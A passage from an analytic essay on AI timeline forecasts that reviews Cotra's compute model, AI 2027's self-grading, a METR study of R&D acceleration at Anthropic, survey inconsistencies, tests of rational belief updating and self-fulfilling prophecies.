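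She had warned readers about this input, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and argued that the model, though it looked complicated, might depend on one or two guesses. Most critics focused on the strange biological comparisons, which turned out to matter much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the most plausible one.

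The model's forecast was also overconfident, with less than a 10% chance given to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, blamed this on the use of single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had used a range of 1.2x to 3x a year for algorithmic progress, an early date would have looked much less surprising.

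Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The corrected model's date of 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but that agreement doesn't show that the model is accurate. The evidence so far supports her method of tracking effective compute and counts strongly against one of her inputs. It doesn't establish how much effective compute AGI needs.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, about 15 months before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI. In his version of 2022, companies trained their language models further to make them into chatbots, which people paid for because they were fun to talk to. By 2023 in the story, the largest systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the hype was enormous.

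The website of AI 2027, his later scenario, also credits him with predicting that AI systems would reason by writing out intermediate steps, that developers would get better answers by using more compute to answer each question, and that the United States would sharply restrict exports of AI chips.

He also made some clear mistakes. He predicted that in 2025 AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. Meta's Cicero system had already finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He expected hype to fade in 2024 as companies stopped training much larger systems, but investment kept growing. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, though nothing that extreme has happened.

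So he was better at predicting what companies would build than how society would respond, much like the people who overestimated public concern in the 2025 survey. But the story gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised he should have been by the results. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and we remember this story partly because it did well, while nobody publishes retrospectives on the ones that were forgotten.

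### AI 2027 starts slowly

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in AI 2027. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Pace here means how fast events move through the story:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months the scenario takes to reach today's level}}{\text{months that have really passed}}.$$

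AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and had AI become a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. If events kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace throughout, twelve real months would cover about eight months of the scenario, and AI would reach this level in about March 2028. At 75%, it would do so in November 2027.

Coding benchmarks show how the grading works and how much judgement it needs. In a forum comment from the summer of 2025 (*tdko's shortform*), tdko pointed out that AI 2027 required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. Scores had therefore risen 11 of the required 21 points, which is 52% of the scenario's pace if its score rises evenly, or 45% if progress is measured in log-odds. The record at the end of the year, 80.9%, was still below the 85% forecast for the summer.

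A scorecard involves hundreds of choices like this, and the forecasters made them when grading their own predictions. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, how to score the vague ones, and how to average a benchmark score with a company's revenue. They didn't necessarily grade themselves generously, since they concluded that progress had been slower than they predicted, which isn't what someone trying to look prescient would choose. But a different grader could easily have reached 50% or 80%, and the difference between 65% and 75% is probably smaller than the error in either figure.

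The 2025 predictions also test the least controversial part of the scenario, since they mostly extended existing trends by a few months. AI 2027 became famous for its claim that AI would then start to speed up AI research, and the first detailed evidence on that came in November 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company was improving its AI faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

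According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

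The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to those since, and from these it got its estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year as in the two years before.

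That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be the misleading ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite concern that Anthropic may optimise heavily for the benchmarks in its own index.

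The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included new models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone with only the public models could have argued that the trend was unchanged apart from one jump at Mythos.

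Explaining why progress sped up was harder than measuring it. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, but much less certain of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff's claim to be 12 times as productive came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

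In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. This may not contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But it makes the 80% figure seem less certain. Naam also thinks that much of the acceleration visible in public data was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier.

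### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind about this several times during the study. Without the redacted evidence, readers can't judge which of those views was best supported.

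The public can see only the weaker part of the case. Someone who trusts METR should give its conclusion more weight than the benchmark data alone would justify, because METR saw much more. But outsiders can't check whether the non-public evidence supports a figure of 2 or merely fails to rule it out. Scripps News also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster and make the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

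Anthropic's August risk report gives outsiders a reason to want more than a summary. The public version said that AI had made the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

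Nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2 when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. This matters because companies attach safety commitments to thresholds of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

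### A result the model had almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, times as fast.

Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this result less than a 4% chance. A model that produces many numbers will sometimes be far off on one, but this miss should still make us trust this model less.

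How much less depends on the alternatives. Suppose you were 80% sure that the model's distribution was sound, and you thought that a better one would have given this result a 25% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the result, your confidence in the model should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.39.$$

One surprise is enough to turn fair confidence in a forecast into doubt, but we can't tell from it whether the distribution was too slow, too narrow or both. Shifting the whole distribution earlier would fix the miss, but so would widening it, and a wider distribution also assigns more probability to AI arriving late.

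All this assumes that the speedup is 1.7. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speedup of 1.24. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. On that reading, Greenblatt was right and there is much less for the AI Futures Model to explain. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 for overall progress, AI's contribution would be 1.32.

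Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One source of error they suspected involves AI that is almost good enough to be an Automated Coder. They also inferred that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently added more to research productivity than earlier points did. If so, a forecaster could have predicted the benchmark scores correctly and still underestimated the gain in research productivity.

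The runs they kept after the surprise have another problem. In the typical run that matches the 1.7 speedup, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Anthropic's staff, however, told METR that AI was helping people do research but wasn't yet making very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Both accounts may be true, since an assistant can have good taste without working alone. But if AI's taste is worse than in that run, the speedup must come from something the model leaves out, and the model's predictions about what happens next deserve less weight.

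### Sixteen-minute tasks

Naam bases his case against the time-horizon charts on data OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in their own work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

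METR-style time horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was further off, by a factor of more than 100. It predicted that AI would by now be able to do software tasks that take people months.

Some of this gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. Sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time could therefore be more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

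A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to. It equals about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would be 20 months behind the chart but improving just as quickly. Naam's more important claim is that slow growth at OpenAI between June and October widened the gap. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the forecasts won't correct them.

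The tasks may have changed over those four months, though. As AI improves, researchers will probably hand over more difficult work, including tasks they wouldn't have given it in June. The success rate for tasks of a given length could then stay flat even if AI got much better. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, but those tasks are less realistic.

### Behind on one measure, ahead on another

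By Lifland and colleagues' reckoning, a 1.7 speedup puts AI five months ahead of AI 2027, which means that the scenario didn't reach that point until about April 2027. By most other measures AI is behind it:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, summer 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| Pace of measurable progress, 2025 | 100% by definition | About 65%, later "more like 75%" |
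| Length of task AI can do, late 2026 | Months, on a METR-style scale | 9 to 16 minutes at 80% success in real company work |
| Speedup of AI progress from AI | 1.7 times by about April 2027 | 1.7 times by November 2026, if METR's estimate is right |

These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because AI can advance faster than the scenario predicts in a given year and still be behind it overall. Suppose the scenario has AI advance by 10 units in its first year and 14 in its second, but AI actually advances by 6.5 and then 16. Its progress in the second year is faster than predicted, but its two-year total is 22.5 units instead of 24.

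AI can also speed up research without being able to do long tasks. If it instantly completes a share $s$ of the work that a researcher would otherwise do, she finishes the whole project

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast. A speedup of 1.7 needs $s$ to be about 41%, and that 41% could consist entirely of short tasks. Real research also has to wait for compute and experiments, so the share would have to be higher. But AI 2027 mostly imagined AI becoming faster and more independent together, and so far the speed seems to have come first.

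The figures also describe different companies. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published anything comparable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found in April that results depended on the measure, with strong evidence of acceleration on three of four. If Anthropic published monthly success rates on its researchers' real tasks, as OpenAI has, outsiders could check whether those rates also began to rise faster after October 2025.

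## Can a forecast be tested before its event arrives?

AGI can only arrive once, so we can't test forecasts of its date by counting how many such events happened when predicted. We can still look for faults in a forecast while we wait by checking whether the forecaster's answers are consistent, whether she changes her mind sensibly, how much probability she gave to dates that have passed, and how well she does on shorter-range questions.

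### Do the answers fit together?

Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which combined researchers' answers from 2023, estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122.

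Many researchers must have held inconsistent views about HLMI and full automation or understood the two questions differently. If every researcher thought that HLMI implied full automation, each would give full automation at least as high a probability as HLMI by any date, so the average would too. The surveyors put many questions to only a random subset of respondents, so the 69-year gap doesn't show that any one researcher contradicted herself. But in 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation, and with groups this large, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

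Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, those asked about it had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last. (The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs.) Thinking about the hardest cases may have pushed their dates back. Some may also have been thinking of adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

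Forecasts for the same milestone can depend on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead), and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Both sets of answers give three points on the same curve, so their medians should be about the same. The median was 2057 (34 years away) with fixed years and 2040 (17 years away) with fixed probabilities.

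Sarma and colleagues put the effect of question wording at 10 to 15 years, but in this survey it was 17 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The surveyors don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that weighting.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, as long as the wording stays the same. Wording can't explain the 13-year fall in the HLMI median between 2022 and 2023, because even the later of the two 2023 answers (34 years) was sooner than the combined answer for 2022 (37 years). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked one group about 10, 20 and 40 years to match the 2016 questions.

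In the 2023 survey, 196 people contradicted themselves by giving at least one set of probabilities that fell as the dates got later, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they had probably misread the question. The surveyors removed these answers.

Other forecasts only appear to contradict each other. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median wait between two events can differ from the gap between their median dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely: weak AGI arrives in 2027 and strong AGI in 2029, weak in 2029 and strong in 2041, or weak in 2035 and strong in 2036. Her median dates are 2029 for weak AGI and 2036 for strong AGI, seven years apart, but her median wait is two years.

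A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Someone who expects every AI milestone in the year 2500 will never contradict himself.

### Changing your mind at the right rate

A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects her estimate next year to be 60% on average, she should say 60% now.

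A forecaster may know which way her next revision will probably go. Suppose she gives an event a 10% chance of happening each year, and so a 65% chance of happening within ten years. If the first year passes without the event, her probability for the same deadline falls to 61%. At the start, she sees a 90% chance of this small fall and a 10% chance of a jump to 100%, so her average expected change is zero. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake.

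The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test of how much people change their minds. If $p_t$ is the probability at time $t$, then for a rational forecaster

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\big[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\big].$$

The left side is the expected movement, the sum of her squared revisions. The right side is the expected fall in her uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when she says 50% and zero when she is certain. On average, her squared revisions should add up to no more than the fall in her uncertainty.

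The proof takes one line. For a single revision, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}).$$

Since $p_{t+1}$ equals $p_t$ on average, this is zero on average.

Two coin tosses illustrate the result. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125 in both cases. The average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

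Now suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 50%, then 30%, 60%, 40% and 70% in successive years. Her movement is

$$0.2^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.3^2=0.26,$$

while her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.21, or by 0.04. She has moved 6.5 times as much as her fall in uncertainty would justify on average, which looks like overreaction.

But one series like this proves very little. If a rational forecaster starts at 50% and continues until the question resolves, her expected movement is 0.25. Because movement can't be negative, the chance that it reaches $m$ is at most $0.25/m$. For 0.26 that limit is 96%, so she may be perfectly rational and have had an unusual run of news. Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above about 2.07 would be suspicious at the usual 5% level, and they think the true threshold is about 1.31. At her current rate, she would need 20 years of revisions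 to reach 1.31.

With many independent series, the lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using their standard test, which would take twelve series like hers. They had far more movement than that in their data from a tournament in which over 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a lasting habit. Random noise in people's answers also adds movement, but the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess.

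It's difficult to get that many independent series for AI. If a hundred people all changed their AGI forecasts because of ChatGPT, their revisions are closer to one independent series than to a hundred.

Most AI forecasters publish dates instead of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected dates, however erratic, can prove a forecaster irrational unless we also know how uncertain she was. On average, the squared revisions to her mean date should add up to the fall in her variance. If her standard deviation is eight years, her variance is 64, and a three-year revision accounts for only 9 of that, so she could reasonably make several.

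Medians are even harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, will always give a median the same number of years away, so her median moves a year later with every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The historical tendency of AGI forecasts to move later by about a year per year could therefore be rational, even though it looks like bias.

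### Three revision histories

The AI researcher surveys are the longest series:

| Asked in | HLMI, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published 2026) | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI median moved earlier in all three revisions, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. The 2023 survey also covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, though those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

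In the 2023 revision, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have learned something important about the later stages of AI development that didn't affect the near-term tasks. I suspect many of them were also reacting to the excitement after ChatGPT, which would affect forecasts of a vague, distant milestone more than forecasts of a specific task like folding laundry.

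Metaculus forecasts moved further. Sarma and colleagues report that the predicted wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five, even on questions with a robotics test. They count the five years from 2025 but don't say when the wait was 50 years. If the five-year figure is right, forecasters expected AGI in about 2030. By July 2026, their median for the question with a robotics test was October 2032, about two years later.

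*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* also finds that most forecasters moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, and that several then moved later, including the Metaculus crowd and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its author had to guess some of the ranges. A reversal like this adds movement without necessarily reducing uncertainty, but we can't run the test on medians alone. With the full history of the crowd's distribution, we could calculate the crowd's probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035, for each month and test those probabilities.

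The AI Futures Project changed its milestones as well as its dates:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 most likely, median later | 2027 most likely, median later |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 |
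| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Press reports exaggerated the first revision. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 was their most likely year, not their median, and "early 2030s" fits Lifland's new median better than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now "a bit longer still". Sarma and colleagues also describe his forecast as moving from about 2027 to about 2030.

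The November 2026 revision is easy to underestimate because the date given in August, "November 2027", was for AC, while the date given in November, "2027", was for SAR, which is harder. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from around the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, probably a shift of about a year or more in less than three months.

This revision was dramatic, but it can't fail the movement test on its own, because Kokotajlo started from a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Any single revision from 50% reduces uncertainty by exactly as much as it moves the forecast. If he went to 80%, for example, both figures would be 0.09. The group's model gave almost no probability to the speedup inferred from METR's study, and that is stronger evidence of a mistake.

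The AI Futures Project gave reasons for its April revision, including METR's new measurements and the success of AI coding tools. It also gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. Listing reasons helps readers judge whether a revision was a sensible size, which the dates alone don't show.

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a strong signal because it appears across several forecasting methods. The shift is evidence that forecasters have seen reasons to expect earlier dates. But a forecaster who expected their date to keep getting earlier should already have moved it, so the shift so far doesn't imply that dates will keep moving in that direction. The methods also aren't very independent, since people using all of them watched the same AI systems improve.

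### What quiet years tell us

Each year without AGI is slight evidence against forecasts that it would arrive soon. If a forecaster gave probability $F(s)$ to AGI arriving by date $s$, and it hasn't arrived by then, she gave probability $1-F(s)$ to what happened. We use this likelihood to compare her with other forecasters.

The 2016 survey, for instance, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and so a 90% chance of not arriving by then. It didn't arrive, an outcome to which a sceptic who had given HLMI a 1% chance would have assigned 99%. If we had trusted the two forecasts equally before, we should now give the survey's a weight of 48% and the sceptic's 52%, so after nine years we have learned almost nothing about which was right.

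A quiet period should also change the rest of the forecast. The probability of arrival by a later date $t$ becomes

$$\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}.$$

Because HLMI has not yet arrived, the 2016 survey's 50% probability that it would arrive by 2061 falls to 44%, which pushes the median later than 2061. Yet the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 2042, so other evidence must have affected their forecasts much more than the absence of HLMI.

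We can also treat each year as a separate trial. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving every year and another gives it 3%. After $n$ quiet years, the evidence favours the slower forecaster by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.97}{0.85}\right)^n.$$

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 3%. Each year without AGI multiplies the odds in favour of the slower forecaster by 0.97/0.85, or about 1.14. The combined factor is 1.5 after three years and 1.9 after five, and it takes more than 17 years to reach 10. If AGI then arrives, its arrival favours the faster forecaster by a factor of 5, which cancels out about 12 of the years without it.

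It may be better to count trials by research effort than by calendar year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson that estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 mainly from the fact that nobody has built it yet. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on the problem counts as one trial. If that total grows by 20% in a year, the year contains about 18 trials. A year without AGI is therefore stronger evidence that AGI is hard to build when the field is growing quickly than when it is barely growing.

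Forecasts that concentrate their probability on the near future are much easier to test. Suppose Lifland and colleagues mean 60% when they say that SAR is likely in 2027, and a sceptic gives it 10%. If 2027 passes with neither SAR nor a substantial deliberate slowdown, the evidence will favour the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. That one year would be slightly stronger evidence than five quiet years were for the two forecasters above. But it would barely distinguish Lifland and colleagues from Zvi, whose probability was only slightly under 50%.

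### From one year to fifteen

We could also trust long-range forecasts more when they come from people who forecast well over shorter periods. But Sarma and colleagues argue that someone may be well calibrated on whether AI will pass a benchmark next year and badly calibrated on when it will reach human-level general intelligence. This is plausible, but they give no data on how often it happens.

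They also cite Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, but that comparison rested on misread data. They say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts and superforecasters. This matters less than it might, because the two groups' latest median AGI dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were only three years apart.

Some evidence comes from long-range forecasts outside AI. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chances of nuclear proliferation and of changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists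 had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

This suggests that some forecasting skill can last for decades, and that short-range results may help identify in which areas. But few countries acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders in any given decade, so assuming little change is usually a good start. AI forecasters, by contrast, have to predict how long rapid change will continue. Grace and colleagues are cautious about their own respondents, noting that Tetlock and other researchers have found that subject experts often forecast poorly.

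Small errors also grow over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI capability doubles every four months when it really doubles every five. After a year she expects it to have grown 8 times, but it has grown 5.3 times. She is off by a factor of 1.5, which measurement error could easily hide. If both rates continued for fifteen years, she would be off by a factor of 512. A forecaster with the correct doubling time might get a similar score after the first year, so one-year questions can't reliably show which forecaster is right.

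Over long periods, a forecaster also has to predict when a trend will end. Someone can do well on one-year questions for a decade by extending every trend, then miss the year when progress stalls or suddenly speeds up. Her earlier scores would be little evidence of her ability to predict that change.

A direct test would compare the same people's scores on short-range and long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already forecast results on a programming benchmark for both 2026 and 2030, so in 2031 researchers could check whether the people who did well on the 2026 question also did well on the 2030 one. That would still only test forecasts five years ahead.

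## How can announcing a forecast change what happens?

All of these tests assume that forecasting an event doesn't affect its outcome. This is safe in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. But a prediction about people can change what they do, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

His best-known example is the Last National Bank, an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent and doing well until a rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their money, and the queue alarms others. The bank would have survived for years without the rumour, but it is insolvent by the end of the next day.

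Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that such prophecies produce a "reign of error", because the people who made them can cite what happened as proof that they were right all along.

Merton applied his idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could find no other jobs, so they took the jobs of people on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. This is better evidence than the unionists had, since it compares what happens with and without the belief.

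In a footnote, Merton also described the opposite case, in which a prediction changes people's behaviour so much that the prediction fails. He called it a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating" is now the usual term. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper named the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps cause the event or prevents it. In the myth, Oedipus's parents abandon him as a baby because of a prophecy that he will kill his father. He therefore grows up without knowing his father, and later kills him in a quarrel, thinking he is a stranger. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats "Oedipus effect" as one of several later names for Merton's idea.

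In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define such predictions more exactly. He discussed a standard example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so there is no glut and the price may even rise.

By Buck's definition, a prediction is reflexive only if its truth depends on whether people hear it. They must believe it because somebody published it, and they must act on that belief. Something about its publication or the consequences must also be abnormal, or at least unexpected. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, agreed that we need to distinguish normal from disturbed conditions to say which predictions are reflexive.

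The last condition is awkward for scoring forecasts. If an economist allows for the farmers' reaction and predicts the price correctly, her forecast has still changed the price, even though nothing unexpected happened. For AI timelines, it's more useful to count such a forecast as reflexive too.

### The response function

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning that any forecast with enough authority and reach will change what people do, and so change the outcome. If the forecaster corrects her forecast to allow for this, people will react to the corrected forecast too, and the corrections may never end.

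We can test this argument by writing $f(p)$ for the true chance of an event after someone has announced that its probability is $p$. This is the response function. A forecast is accurate after publication only if

$$f(p) = p.$$

A value of $p$ that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point.

Suppose that an AI milestone becomes more likely when people expect it, because investors then spend more on reaching it, and that

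$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

If the true chance of an event is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the announced forecast, a forecaster who announces 80% makes the true chance 68%. If she corrects her forecast to 68%, the chance falls to 61%, and if she then announces 61%, it falls to about 56%. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the forecasts approach 50%, which is the only accurate forecast because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. She could have solved the equation and announced 50% at the start.

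Here $f(0)$ is 20%, but the chance of the milestone may be different if she says nothing, because announcing that something is impossible may discourage investors far more than silence would. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from public ones, which can affect the outcome.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon studied forecasts of elections in the same year. A published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect). All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists as long as $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

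Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let $g(p) = f(p) - p$ be the error in the forecast, meaning the true chance minus the announced chance. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true chance can't be lower, so $g(0) \ge 0$. If she announces 100%, the true chance can't be higher, so $g(1) \le 0$. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point the forecast is accurate.

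Proving that an accurate forecast exists doesn't show that repeated correction will find it. If $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecaster who starts at 80% will correct to 20%, then back to 80%, forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be accurate. In *Reflexive Prediction*, their 1965 reply to Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that he had misunderstood their theorem to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the people who react to her.

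### Can a forecaster find the accurate number?

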